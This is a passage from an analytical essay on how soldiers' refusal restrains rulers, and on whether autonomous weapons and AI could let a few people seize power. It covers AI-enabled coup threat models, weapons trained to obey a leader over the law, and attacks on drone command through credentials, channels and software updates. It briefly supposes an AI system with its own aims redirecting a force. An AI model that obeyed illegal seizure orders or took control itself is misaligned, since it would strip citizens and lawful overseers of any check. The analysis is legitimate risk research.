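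*Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* (Torigian, 2026) reports that General Xu passed the order to his army by telephone despite his objections, and that his fellow officers persuaded him the next day to lead the army after all. But Yang Shangkun, a vice chairman of the commission that runs the Chinese military, had already decided the previous night to remove him, and the 38th Group Army set off for Beijing without him. Residents blocked its way on 20 May, but on 3 and 4 June soldiers fired on protesters and bystanders, killing hundreds of unarmed people, and by some estimates thousands, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*.

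Xu didn't expect his refusal to stop the operation. He told the court he had thought the army should carry out the order, though he was unwilling to take part himself. Torigian recounts that Xu also argued in his defence that the soldiers would have enforced martial law with or without him. He was probably right, because a general can order 15,000 soldiers into action only while his superiors leave him in his post. If he refuses, they can replace him and still deploy all of his soldiers.

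Many others had doubts. Seven retired generals wrote a letter calling for a peaceful solution, and two retired marshals did the same. Xu Feng, who commanded the 116th Division, kept his troops in the eastern suburbs and pretended that his radio was broken. His division stayed out of the violence, but by 3 June Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, had brought in units from all over the country, so no single commander could block him. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Losses in Tiananmen Square* suggests that he used so many units to prevent any one army or regional commander from dominating.

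Some officers believed that the order was valid only if Deng, Yang and Zhao Ziyang, the party's general secretary, all signed it, something like a three-of-three rule. Torigian reports that Yang mentioned this belief a few days after the order went out. Zhao opposed martial law, and if the tanks had needed his signature to start, he could have kept them in their garrisons. But nothing enforced the rule, and Zhao accepted that Deng had the right to decide.

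Deng also had advantages that the East German leaders lacked. He had two weeks to replace doubters and bring in new troops, whereas Hackenberg had less than an hour. Torigian argues that men of Deng's generation saw him as their natural leader, a revolutionary veteran whom they couldn't reject without rejecting the party. Hume would have called this belief an opinion of right, and even officers who thought the decision was terrible shared it.

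### Hiring soldiers who won't refuse

A ruler who fears that his soldiers will side with protesters can recruit soldiers who have little in common with them. Bahrain's royal family is Sunni, while most of the country's citizens are Shia. For years the monarchy had kept most Shia out of the army and police and hired Sunnis from Pakistan, Jordan, Syria and Yemen. When mass protests began in February 2011, these forces cleared the protesters' camp at the Pearl Roundabout in the capital, killing several people. The protesters came back, but in March about 1,000 Saudi soldiers and 500 police officers from the United Arab Emirates arrived to support the government, and Bahrain's own forces cleared the roundabout for good. Meanwhile, a Pakistani foundation with military ties was advertising for former soldiers to join Bahrain's National Guard.

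There was no large defection in Bahrain, and the monarchy survived. Foreign recruits depend on the ruler for their pay, homes and often their right to stay, and they have no relatives in the crowd. The royal family evidently preferred not to risk relying on local Shia soldiers, though this case doesn't prove that they would have refused orders. This approach is hard to copy in a large country. Bahrain had only about 1.2 million inhabitants, while a country the size of China could not recruit enough foreigners to police its population.

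Foreign soldiers can also protect a lawful government. When soldiers in Benin tried to take power in December 2025, loyal troops defeated them within hours with the help of Nigerian air strikes and a quick intervention by the West African bloc ECOWAS, according to the Journal of Democracy.

### When soldiers are the danger

Soldiers can demand payment from a ruler who can't govern without them. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard, the emperor's bodyguard in Rome, murdered the emperor Pertinax less than three months into his reign, partly because he had tried to impose discipline. The Roman historian Cassius Dio describes how the guards then auctioned the throne at their camp. Didius Julianus outbid one rival by offering each guard 25,000 sesterces, which was several years' pay. Julianus ruled for 66 days. Septimius Severus marched on Rome with the legions of the Danube, and the Senate condemned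 Julianus to death. Severus dismissed the whole Guard and replaced it with his own men.

A force strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it, a problem political scientists call the *guardianship dilemma*. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites Milan Svolik's finding that coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. By Singh's count, reported in Lawfare, 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa and half of those in Asia had at least one coup attempt between 1950 and 2000.

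Svolik explains coups as the breakdown of a bargain. An army that a dictator needs for repression can demand money and influence in return, and it may stage a coup if it believes he has broken his promises. McMahon and Slantchev doubt that armies are often mistaken about this, because generals can usually see their own budget. In their model, a general considering a coup must take into account that he will then face the enemy he was supposed to protect the ruler from.

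Suppose that ruling the country is worth 100 to a general and serving loyally is worth 50, but that either is worth nothing if the enemy wins. Attempting a coup reduces his payoff by 10 and succeeds 80% of the time. If the enemy is weak and he would beat it 80% of the time, loyalty is worth 40 to him (0.8 × 50) and a coup is worth 54 (0.8 × 0.8 × 100 − 10). If the enemy is strong and he would beat it only 20% of the time, loyalty is worth 10 and a coup is worth 6. A serious threat makes him loyal because, even if his coup succeeded, he would probably lose power to the enemy.

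The ruler can manage this risk as long as she knows how strong the enemy is, since she can adjust the general's pay and weapons accordingly. McMahon and Slantchev argue that the trouble comes when the general knows the enemy's strength better than she does, because she then arms him heavily against an enemy he knows to be weak.

A general with these motives makes the same calculation whether or not the ruler is a tyrant. He would overthrow an elected president as readily as a dictator, and he would protect either for a high enough salary.

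Soldiers can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear a competent army less for its ability to stage a coup than for its weak incentive to save them from an uprising, since such an army often survives a change of regime intact. Egypt's generals stood aside in February 2011 while crowds forced out Hosni Mubarak, and then governed the country themselves for over a year. In July 2013 they removed the elected president who had followed him, and the next month the security forces killed hundreds of that president's supporters in Cairo. The army's unwillingness to shoot protesters for Mubarak's sake in 2011 had not meant that it was on their side.

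### Setting one force against another

Rulers have tried to get soldiers' protection without the danger of a coup. In 1999 James Quinlivan, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, called the methods he found in Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia *coup-proofing*. These regimes filled sensitive posts with relatives and members of trusted tribes or sects, built a second armed force alongside the regular army, and ran several security agencies that watched the soldiers and each other.

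Keeping a second armed force is a crude way to divide command. *Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) tests how well this works. De Bruin calls it counterbalancing, which means using presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside the army's chain of command. For the book that followed, she used more than 2,200 sources to record the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years (*6+1 Questions*, 2021). She also included rulers who fell. Earlier research had often looked only at rulers who counterbalanced and stayed in power, which made it hard to tell whether the rival forces had saved them.

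De Bruin found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance, but that such rulers don't face fewer attempts. Attempts become more likely in the year after a ruler creates a new force, perhaps because the army resents its new rival. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État* points out that she can't rule out another explanation, that rulers create new forces when they already sense a coup coming. In contrast to De Bruin, Jonathan Powell found in 2012 that countries with paramilitary forces had fewer coup attempts as well as fewer successful ones, according to the survey in *Coup proofing latent concept and measurement*.

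De Bruin also examined sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, to see why rival forces help stop coups. Their motive to resist seems to have mattered more than the difficulty plotters have in coordinating with officers they rarely meet. Members of a presidential guard expect a new regime to disband them, so they have a reason to fight for the old one. If this is right, dividing an army into pieces smaller than the decisive share isn't enough to stop a plotter. The commanders of the other pieces must also want to resist him, and Singh's officers, who mostly want to be on the winning side, might not.

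Resisting a coup can lead to civil war. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, but another in 1965 grew into a civil war. De Bruin finds that coups are more likely to escalate like this when the ruler has an armed counterweight to the regular military. Yet *Will there be blood?* (De Bruin 2019), which covers 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, reports that coups against rulers with such counterweights are no more violent than other coups. Just under half of all the attempts involved deaths. Both findings can be true if counterweights rarely add to the deaths in the attempt itself but occasionally turn a failed or half-finished coup into a war.

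For citizens, the greater danger is that a force which can stop the army from overthrowing a ruler can also stop it from refusing his orders. In March 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, retreating soldiers of the regular army helped start an uprising against Saddam Hussein. His Republican Guard, better paid and better equipped, stayed loyal and crushed it. In De Bruin's statistics, a guard of this kind would count as a success if it defeated a coup. The statistics don't measure how often such forces help rulers break the law, because she studied attempts to remove a ruler and left out self-coups, in which a ruler seizes more power than the law allows.

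### How often refusal works

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compares 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or gain independence. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Nonviolent campaigns did much better when members of the security forces defected.

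This probably overstates how much defections achieve. If soldiers wait to see who is winning, many will defect because the campaign is about to succeed, and defections will then be associated with victories they did not cause. Some defections clearly did change the outcome, as Alpha's refusal did in Moscow, but the average effect is hard to estimate from a list of campaigns. Success has also become rarer. Chenoweth wrote in 2020 that only about a third of nonviolent revolutions had succeeded since 2010, and suggested that governments had learned to handle them better and that the campaigns had become smaller.

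On the other hand, the historical record leaves out orders that rulers wanted to give but didn't because they doubted anyone would obey. There may be many of these. Leipzig was nearly one, and if Hackenberg had trusted his men a little more, the protests there might have ended in a massacre, as the protests in Beijing did. So the need for soldiers has probably restrained rulers more than the known mutinies suggest, mostly by making extreme orders risky to give.

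The need for soldiers' consent has been an unreliable restraint on rulers. It failed in Beijing, where the ruler had time and replacement troops, and in Bahrain, where he had chosen his soldiers in case of a revolt. It also tends to work late, when a crowd is already in the street and a few officers have minutes to guess what the others will do. Many dictatorships have had no other safeguard, though nobody designing a constitution would rely on this one alone.

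How much the need for soldiers' consent restrains a ruler depends heavily on how many soldiers he needs. With $100 million a year to spend on loyalty, he can give 2,000 soldiers $50,000 each or 200 soldiers $500,000 each, and it's far easier to find 200 people he trusts and have them watched. Any technology that let 200 people do the work of 2,000 would therefore give rulers a good deal more freedom, even if they still needed some soldiers. Some writers fear that autonomous weapons will let rulers do without soldiers altogether.

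## Whether autonomous weapons free rulers from needing soldiers

The argument that they do has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A ruler needs many willing people to use force, and that need restrains him.
2. Autonomous weapons can do those people's work.
3. The weapons obey whoever controls them.
4. Very few people can hold that control.
5. Therefore a very small group could hold decisive force with nobody able to stop it.

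Each premise goes too far as it stands, but a plotter could manage with weaker versions of all four.

Human Rights Watch (2012) made an early version of the argument, writing that tyrants "cannot always count on human armies to do their bidding" because morality, empathy, loyalty to a community and fear of punishment limit what soldiers will do. The novelist Daniel Suarez drew on history to make a similar argument in a TED talk, *The kill decision shouldn't belong to a robot* (2013). He said that in 1400, anyone who could afford castles and armour could dominate a population. Gunpowder, he argued, made the number of fighters matter more, so rulers had to rely on more of their people and began to share power with them. He feared that autonomous weapons could reverse "a five-century trend toward democracy" because they need very few people.

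This history is oversimplified, since Tsarist Russia and the Soviet Union raised some of the largest conscript armies ever without giving the conscripts much say in government. But the argument needs only the more modest claim that soldiers sometimes refuse orders. *Near-Term Risk* (2013), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong about the talk, pointed out that even someone like Hitler has to convince his soldiers, whereas nobody has to convince a drone. It added that a factory might produce an army of drones faster than a country can raise soldiers, who take 18 years to grow up.

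### What soldiers' consent is worth

Soldiers often obey terrible orders, as they did in Beijing in 1989, so a ruler who replaces them with autonomous weapons may be escaping only a weak restraint. Kyle Bogosian, who served in a field artillery unit, described an ordinary bombardment in a 2017 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. An observer requests fire on a position. A fire direction centre checks the coordinates for civilians and friendly troops, then passes an angle to the gun crews, who fire. Soldiers memorise their rules of engagement, which Bogosian calls an algorithm, and by his account nobody considers whether the killing is right. He concluded that replacing soldiers with machines loses little of moral value.

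But his example also shows a human check that the machines might remove. If the coordinates were those of the parliament, the people in the fire direction centre would notice, and they could refuse without needing a philosophical argument. Torges writes that soldiers generally obey, but have a little room to question an order that doesn't fit what they see, to delay a reckless one, and to refuse one that is "manifestly unlawful", though most may never use that room.

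Soldiers' power to refuse orders probably restrains leaders most in countries where coups are rarely attempted, which makes the restraint hard to see. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report published by Forethought, argues that mature democracies rarely have even attempted coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Leaders in these countries may also not want to give orders that soldiers would refuse, but some of them may not want to because they know they would fail. Davidson and colleagues suspect that many potential plotters are opportunists, who would consider seizing power only if they had a clear chance.

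An autonomous fleet that a country's leader can command alone could give every future leader the opportunity to seize power without anyone's help. Suppose one leader in fifty would try. The probability that at least one of the next twelve would do so is then 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. The government that builds the fleet may be trustworthy, but it can't choose all of its successors.

### Mechanics, fuel and factories

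Machines already do some of soldiers' work. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler et al., 2025) lists systems that use AI to choose targets or coordinate forces in the air, on land, at sea and in headquarters. Suarez expected armies to keep moving decisions from people to machines for two practical reasons. The video recorded by American drones grew from 71 hours in 2004 to 300,000 hours in 2011, more than people could watch, and an enemy can jam the link between a drone and its pilot.

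A weapon that picks its own targets still needs people to fuel, arm and repair it and carry it to the launch site. By the US Air Force's count in the early 2010s, keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took about 168 people, while an F-16 fighter mission took fewer than 100. This comparison slightly overstates the drone's relative need for people, because an F-16 stays up for only a few hours. Many of the 168 were pilots and analysts, whom autonomy could replace, but the drone would still need mechanics.

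In principle, the mechanics could restrain a ruler as soldiers do, by refusing to work, but they are in a worse position to do it. A rifleman can see the crowd he is supposed to shoot at, while a mechanic who charges a drone's battery may not know where it will fly the next day. A tank commander who refuses can take his tanks to the other side, as Major Yevdokimov did in Moscow, but a mechanic who changes sides can't bring the drones with him. The Moscow coup lasted three days, and a fleet that was fuelled and armed beforehand might carry out its attacks before a strike by mechanics could ground it.

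Over months, the ruler would depend more on the mechanics who maintain his drones. He could threaten them with the drones, though these would soon run out of charged batteries if the mechanics all stopped work together. But each mechanic obeys because he expects the others to, which is the problem Hume saw among a tyrant's guards. It's easier for a ruler to keep a few hundred mechanics obedient in this way than an army of thousands.

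A ruler would also need people outside the armed forces to collect taxes and run the power stations. The political scientist Heather Roff considered this objection in *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016), on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. She agreed that institutions consist of people who want something in return for their support. But every oppressive regime so far has relied on human enforcers, who are corruptible and fickle. Roff thought that automated enforcers linked to surveillance systems could frighten even a ruler's inner circle into supporting him. Any supporters he still had to pay would be fewer, so he could pay each one more.

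Davidson and colleagues imagine robots that replace the mechanics and the striking workers too. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 once factories make them in large numbers. They wrote in April 2025 that the dangers they described would require AI far more capable than any that existed then. Without such robots, a ruler with a fleet of drones might not need soldiers' consent for the few days it takes to seize power, but he would still need a good deal of cooperation to govern afterwards.

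### Loyalty to one person

A ruler must keep earning soldiers' loyalty, whereas a developer can build obedience into a weapon's software. Davidson and colleagues expect pressure to make AI follow the law, especially in armed forces, where many people will scrutinise it, so they don't expect military AI to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default. But they worry that a determined leader could overcome that pressure, and they sketch how this might happen.

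In their story, tensions with a rival power are rising and military officials are buying robots to replace soldiers. The head of state is commander-in-chief, so he insists that the robots obey him. The developers are in a hurry and train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first if they conflict. As a result, the robots will sometimes obey him even when his orders are illegal and could enable a coup.

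Autonomous weapons could free a ruler from needing soldiers even if no one was plotting to seize power when they were deployed. Heads of state are usually the lawful commanders, so a demand that weapons obey the elected leader sounds like ordinary civilian control of the military. Rules for when weapons should refuse a leader's orders are also hard to specify. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the supreme court may each insist that the other is breaking the law, and a weapon may lack the context to judge between them. Davidson and colleagues add that a leader could use AI to write a legal justification designed to persuade the weapons.

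Bogosian is more optimistic. He expects a machine that can reason about military rules and its own duties to be as suspicious of strange, apparently unlawful orders as a human soldier is. Developers may well manage to build weapons that refuse such orders, but Human Rights Watch had already warned that "unscrupulous governments could opt to turn the ethical switch off", and a developer could secretly program the weapons to obey someone else. Whether weapons obey whoever controls them therefore depends on how people build them, which a ruler can influence.

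If he succeeded, he might not need his fellow plotters for long. People who put a ruler in power can demand payment or remove him, as the Praetorians did with Roman emperors. Davidson and colleagues point out that a ruler with machines that obey him could replace even his closest allies after the coup, which would leave him freer than any dictator in history.

### Who is left in the chain of command

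An army turns one broad order into thousands of narrow ones. Torges gives the example "Take and hold this island", which officers at each level break into smaller tasks until someone is steering a particular ship. Everyone who passes on an order can also delay it, and automating a layer of command removes people who could exercise independent judgement.

He thinks this has begun at the bottom of the chain of command. When one crewed aircraft leads several drones, the drones have replaced human wingmen who could have hesitated or refused. If a lead drone is then told to suppress the air defences in a sector and plans the individual attacks itself, the lowest remaining human is one level further up. In principle, this could continue until a single person commands a network of machines. An outside hacker, an insider planning a coup or an AI system with aims of its own could then redirect the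 whole force by gaining control at the top.

Suppose an unlawful order passes through five officers, each with an independent 20% chance of stopping it. The order gets through 33% of the time (0.8⁵). If machines replace the lowest three officers, it gets through 64% of the time (0.8²), and if they replace all five, it always gets through. A ruler can improve these odds by dismissing whoever refuses, as Deng's government did with General Xu, but that takes time, and he has fewer people to dismiss when the chain is shorter.

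Officers may resist automation because it threatens their role. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, defend what the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, a commander's trained ability to take in a whole situation at a glance. They argue that officers who defer to software will gradually lose this ability, and that if everyone relies on similar models, nobody will notice what those models miss. Officers who believe this will be reluctant to hand over their work.

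But a colonel can want to keep his own job and still prefer drones to unreliable conscripts. If officers at every level reason this way, automation will tend to spread up from the lowest ranks and stop just below the most senior officers, who have the most influence over what gets automated. That would leave a few generals, usually appointed by the ruler, each commanding a large part of the force. Staff work can be automated too. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's AI model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, in Operation Epic Fury.

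Competition could overcome much of the remaining resistance to automation. Torges argues that once an adversary automates, matching it can become "a forced move", and Davidson and colleagues expect officials to dismiss the risk of a coup as speculative when war looks likely. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) fears that "one or a handful of people" could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Business Today (2026) reports that he has since warned of a single leader with ten million drones. A handful of people seems more likely than one, at least at first, because senior officers have so much to lose.

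### An army that cannot mutiny

In many countries, the army has been a greater danger than the president. A colonel who plans a coup needs soldiers who will follow him against the government, but a fleet of drones that accepts orders only from its lawful keyholders would not follow him. The general in McMahon and Slantchev's model weighs the rewards of ruling against those of serving, while a drone has nothing to gain from either. Explaining why dictators would want such weapons, Roff noted that they also never demand higher pay.

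An elected president whose country has had several coups in living memory therefore has a legitimate reason to want an autonomous army, and her voters might well agree. She would no longer have to buy officers' loyalty or set up a rival force to watch them, and she could spend the money on schools instead.

Someone still has to hold the keys to a fleet of autonomous weapons. A general with one of the keys could stage a coup with fewer accomplices than before, and a president could use the fleet to stay in office after losing an election. The weapons would protect a government from people without command authority but make it more dangerous in the hands of people who have that authority. Such a fleet could have helped Benin's government when soldiers tried to overthrow it in December 2025, but East Germany could have used one against the marchers in Leipzig in 1989.

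A long-established democracy would gain little from a fleet of obedient autonomous weapons, because it has few coups to prevent. Countries with a history of coups would gain more, but their courts and parliaments are often weak and would have trouble stopping a president who controlled such a fleet.

### Atrocities with and without orders

Soldiers also commit crimes that nobody ordered. In the discussion of *Near-Term Risk*, one commenter recalled the wars in Vietnam, Bosnia and Iraq and argued that a drone may kill very effectively, but won't torture a prisoner out of boredom, rape anyone or cut off ears as trophies. It also won't loot a shop or take revenge on a village for friends killed nearby. The same commenter noted that an army can log every order a drone receives and the main steps of its decisions, and thought people should campaign for accountable drone warfare instead of a ban.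 Stop Killer Robots quotes the roboticist Ron Arkin, who expects robots to have better sensors than soldiers for "cutting through the fog of war".

The post's author replied that the worry was about genocide and oppression, which a tyrant orders and soldiers might refuse to carry out. This seems right, because autonomous weapons would probably reduce the crimes soldiers commit on their own initiative but make it easier for a ruler to carry out the crimes he wants, and governments organised the largest mass killings of the twentieth century. Another commenter thought soldiers were cruel in Iraq and Bosnia because they saw their victims as the enemy, and would find it harder to treat their own countrymen that way. Bosnia is a weak example of this, since many of the killers there had been their victims' neighbours.

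Logs would help only if someone other than the ruler could read them and act on them. Autonomous weapons could also make mistakes, even under a government that wants to limit the violence. Human Rights Watch argues that these weapons would struggle to tell peaceful protesters from violent ones. Stop Killer Robots adds that people once made similar promises about landmines and cluster munitions. That is only a weak reason for caution, because a drone with a good camera might be able to distinguish a child from a soldier, which a landmine can't do.

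### If only the other side has them

Suarez wanted an international treaty banning these weapons. He accepted that autocratic governments and criminals would "undoubtedly" build them, but asked democracies not to. A commenter on LessWrong objected that if countries outlaw killer robots, "only rogue nations will have massive drone armies". Another replied that this needn't matter much if all the major powers kept to the agreement and only a few minor states broke it.

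Bogosian doubted that countries would keep to an arms control agreement on autonomous weapons. He considered the research on arms control mixed at best, and thought that agreements last only while the weapons are not vital to national security. If autonomous weapons do win wars, a democracy without them could lose to a dictatorship that has them, and its citizens would then live under a ruler whom no soldiers restrain.

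Amodei accepts this reasoning. He supports arming democracies with AI and thinks drones would be key to defending Taiwan, as they have been in Ukraine. But he compares a democracy's weapons to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it, and he wants strong safeguards before anyone relies on fully autonomous weapons. He heads an AI company that supplies defence agencies, so he has a commercial interest in governments buying AI, but his argument is strong.

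Deterring invaders is a reason to have autonomous weapons, but it doesn't settle who may command them. A fleet on the border can deter an invader even if no single person can send it to the capital. Deterrence and shared control conflict mainly when there is too little time to collect several approvals.

### How much of an army is enough

A ruler could gain much of this freedom long before machines replaced every soldier. In the earlier example, the ruler needs 2,000 of the 10,000 soldiers near the capital to clear a square. If his order were so outrageous that 95% of the 10,000 refused, about 500 would obey, a quarter of the number he needs. But if drones did nine-tenths of the work, he would need only 200 people, and the 500 would be enough.

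A reader's comment below Roff's article suggests that riot control robots would still need people to supervise them remotely, but fewer than the police they replaced. Digital records would show what each operator did. The operators would work unarmed in a small number of buildings, where a few armed loyalists could watch over many of them. The commenter added that robots don't have to defend their own lives, so they could use less lethal force and give the protesters fewer martyrs.

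A ruler wouldn't need to automate the whole army. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when these could stop other forces from intervening. A battalion usually has at most about 1,000 soldiers, so three would make up no more than about 3% of an army of 100,000.

The plotters in Moscow had far more than that and still lost, because their commanders hesitated. Drones would follow orders immediately, and if they surrounded parliament within minutes, every other commander might conclude that the coup had already succeeded. On the other hand, soldiers who would hate to fire on their comrades might have few qualms about shooting down drones. In the opening hours, when most officers are waiting to see who will win, the drones' speed probably matters more than soldiers' willingness to shoot them down.

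The proportion of an army that is autonomous is a poor guide to the danger, because even a twentieth of the forces may be decisive if it consists of autonomous drones around the capital and one commander controls them.

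## How control of autonomous weapons can be stolen

Even if that commander is loyal, somebody could still take the drones from him. A thief can target a keyholder's credentials, a keyholder's will, the channel that carries orders, the supply of software, or the weapon itself. The number of keyholders affects the risk to credentials and will, but makes almost no difference to the other three because those attacks bypass the keyholders.

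### What a thief can take

*Credentials* are whatever a keyholder uses to prove who she is, such as a password or a digital signature (data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check). A thief who copies them can pose as her, perhaps without her knowing. Each new keyholder gives the thief another set to steal if any keyholder can act alone, but he needs several sets if several keyholders must agree.

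Thieves can bribe or threaten a keyholder into using her own credentials for them. No security check will catch this, because the signature is really hers. Joint approval helps here too, but less reliably, since thieves can coerce several people at once, as they did in the Northern Bank robbery.

The *channel* is everything between the keyholders and the weapon, including radio links and servers. Suppose a server collects three ministers' signatures and then sends the drones an unsigned order to launch. Whoever controls the server can send the same order without any minister's approval, however many signatures the law requires. Designers can close this gap by having each drone check the signatures itself. A thief who controlled the channel could then stop the drones from acting by blocking orders, but could not take command of them by forging orders.

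But the check is part of the drone's software, so anyone who can replace that software can remove the check, or make it accept a different person's signature, without needing an authorization code. If one engineer can send an update to every drone, one person's approval is enough in practice, even if the law requires several ministers to approve. Requiring more ministers to approve the drones' use would not help, but the government could require several engineers to approve each update.

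Finally, someone with *the weapon itself* and enough time can replace its electronics or remove its explosives. This risk depends on how many weapons an army has, where it keeps them and how well it guards them.

| What the thief takes | Adding people who can each act alone | Requiring more people to agree |
|---|---|---|
| A keyholder's credentials | Raises the risk | Lowers it |
| A keyholder's will | Raises the risk | Lowers it, unless one threat or loyalty sways several |
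| The channel for orders | No change | No change |
| The software supply | No change | No change |
| The weapon itself | No change | No change |

Dividing command among several officers limits what a thief gains by stealing one officer's credentials or by persuading or coercing that officer, but not what the thief gains by compromising a relay or update service that all the officers' drones share.

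### Algiers, April 1961

On the night of 21 April 1961, four French generals who opposed Algerian independence launched a coup in Algiers. At the time, France was preparing to test a nuclear device at Reggan, in the Algerian Sahara. Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012) retells the popular story that French scientists rushed to explode the device before the rebels could get it.

According to the analyst Bruno Tertrais in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013), President Charles de Gaulle did bring the test forward from 1 May, but mainly to show that he was still in charge. Maurice Challe, a leader of the coup, asked General Jean Thiry, who ran the tests, to hold off and keep the bomb for the rebels. Challe was a fellow air force general who knew Thiry well. The commander of French forces in the Sahara sided with the rebels and also put pressure on Thiry.

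Thiry hesitated for about a day. Some soldiers at the site openly sympathised with the coup, so the base commander kept the armoured units out in the desert on the pretext of an exercise. A heavily guarded convoy set off empty while an engineer drove the device's nuclear components to its tower in his own Citroën 2CV. Thiry's team exploded the device at 6:05 on the morning of 25 April, about four hours after the generals in Algiers had given up. The yield was around one kiloton, far below the expected 6 to 18.

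Challe tried to persuade Thiry, apparently without bribing or threatening him. He had no stolen code or forged signature, but he had a chance of success because Thiry couldn't be sure who would be governing Algeria the following week. The site's chain of command added to the risk. The site answered to Paris for the tests and to the Sahara command for territorial defence, but it depended on Algiers for supplies, so anyone who took over Algiers gained some influence over it.

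Tertrais concludes that the device was probably never at real risk. The rebels could hardly have used it as a weapon, because it depended on an assembly mechanism built into the test tower and was not designed to be moved and set off elsewhere. It would have served them mainly as a symbol or a bargaining chip. A depot of armed drones would have been much more useful, since drones are built to travel and attack wherever their commander chooses.

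### Incirlik, July 2016

After part of Turkey's military attempted a coup in July 2016, the government arrested General Bekir Ercan Van, the senior Turkish officer at Incirlik Air Base. Turkish officials said aircraft from the base had refuelled the plotters' F-16 fighters in the air, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Top officers at Incirlik Air Base arrested in Turkey coup attempt* (2016). The United States reportedly kept about 50 nuclear bombs at the base.

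Van commanded the base, but he had no authority over the bombs. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons in Turkey*, a briefing for the US Congress (Woolf, 2016), describes underground vaults guarded by American forces, and bombs that reportedly can't be armed without a code. Most experts thought the bombs were secure, though some speculated that an intruder with inside help might reach the vaults and eventually defeat the locks. The vaults and locks are meant to delay him long enough for American and other NATO forces, which would be using every means available, to recover the weapon.

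If the officials' account is right, using the tanker aircraft for the coup was a seizure of power, because the officers involved had authority over them. Taking the American bombs would have been theft. The same officer can therefore pose both risks, and good protection against one may do nothing to prevent the other.

An army would probably store autonomous drones more like the F-16s than like the bombs, because it needs them for training and everyday operations. But plotters wouldn't need pilots to use the drones, as they did for the F-16s.

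### The drone that Iran kept

Armies lose drones far more often than nuclear bombs because they fly drones over enemy territory. In December 2011 Iran displayed an almost intact American RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy surveillance drone. Iran said its forces had taken control of the aircraft electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. President Barack Obama asked for it back, but Iran kept it and later built drones that closely resembled it.

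Iran's account describes a theft through the drone's electronic links, while in the American account Iran picked up a drone that had come down on its territory. In either case, the number of Americans with the right to give the Sentinel orders made no difference. The aircraft carried no weapons, and its main value to Iran was what engineers could learn by taking it apart.

### Three signatures and one screen

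A 2025 theft from the Dubai-based cryptocurrency exchange Bybit shows how joint approval can fail. Bybit required at least three employees to approve a transfer from its main reserve, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). On 21 February, the employees approved what looked like a routine transfer but sent about $1.5 billion to North Korean hackers, the largest cryptocurrency theft up to that time.

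The hackers got the signers' approval without stealing three sets of credentials or bribing anyone. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) points out that all the signers used the same web page, which an outside supplier ran. Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that the hackers tricked one of the supplier's developers, gained access to its systems and altered the page. The page then showed Bybit's employees the transfer they expected while they were approving a different one.

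The shared page was a common cause. By compromising one developer at another company, the hackers got all the approvals they needed.

The signers also could have checked the transaction on their hardware devices, but they approved it without verifying the full details there, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. Bybit's automated fraud detection didn't stop the transfer either. A security researcher quoted in the article suggests that such systems look for unusual patterns, and that a transaction can appear normal if the attacker gained access by deception.

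More signers might have helped, but only if they had checked independently instead of looking at the same page. Suppose each signer has a 30% chance of checking a transfer on a separate device, and anyone who spots a discrepancy can stop it. A false transfer gets past three signers 34% of the time (0.7³), but past ten only 2.8% of the time. This works only if all ten must review the transfer and one objection is enough to block it. If the system acts on the first three approvals, the other seven signers add no protection.

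Keyholders who approve a strike may depend on their screens even more than Bybit's employees did. A minister who sees ten enemy tanks on a map can't check for herself that they are there. A thief who controls the map could make a column of refugees appear as tanks, and she and two colleagues might approve the attack with genuine signatures.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Whoever receives stolen cryptocurrency can spend it, so one false approval completed the theft. One false order would give a thief only one attack. The keyholders would still control the drones afterward and would presumably be on guard. Commanders might also be able to recall the drones or shoot them down. A massacre would be irreversible, though, whereas investigators froze about $40 million of the money stolen from Bybit.

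The Wilson Center suggests delaying large withdrawals and letting signers preview where the money will go. Keyholders could use similar checks before a planned attack, but they would have no time for a delay when missiles are already on their way.

### One weapon, one unit or the whole fleet

A thief who captures one drone must do roughly the same work again to get another. He could use it to kill people in a crowd, but not to overthrow a government. If he steals an officer's credentials or takes over a local control station, he gets control of the whole unit, which might be ten drones or two hundred.

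A thief can take over a whole fleet of drones without raiding every depot if the drones run identical software, because a flaw in one is present in all of them and one update can reach them all. Once he has found a way in, taking over a thousand drones may take hardly any more effort than taking over two. A stranger could not take control of a thousand soldiers this way, because each of them would have to decide to obey him.

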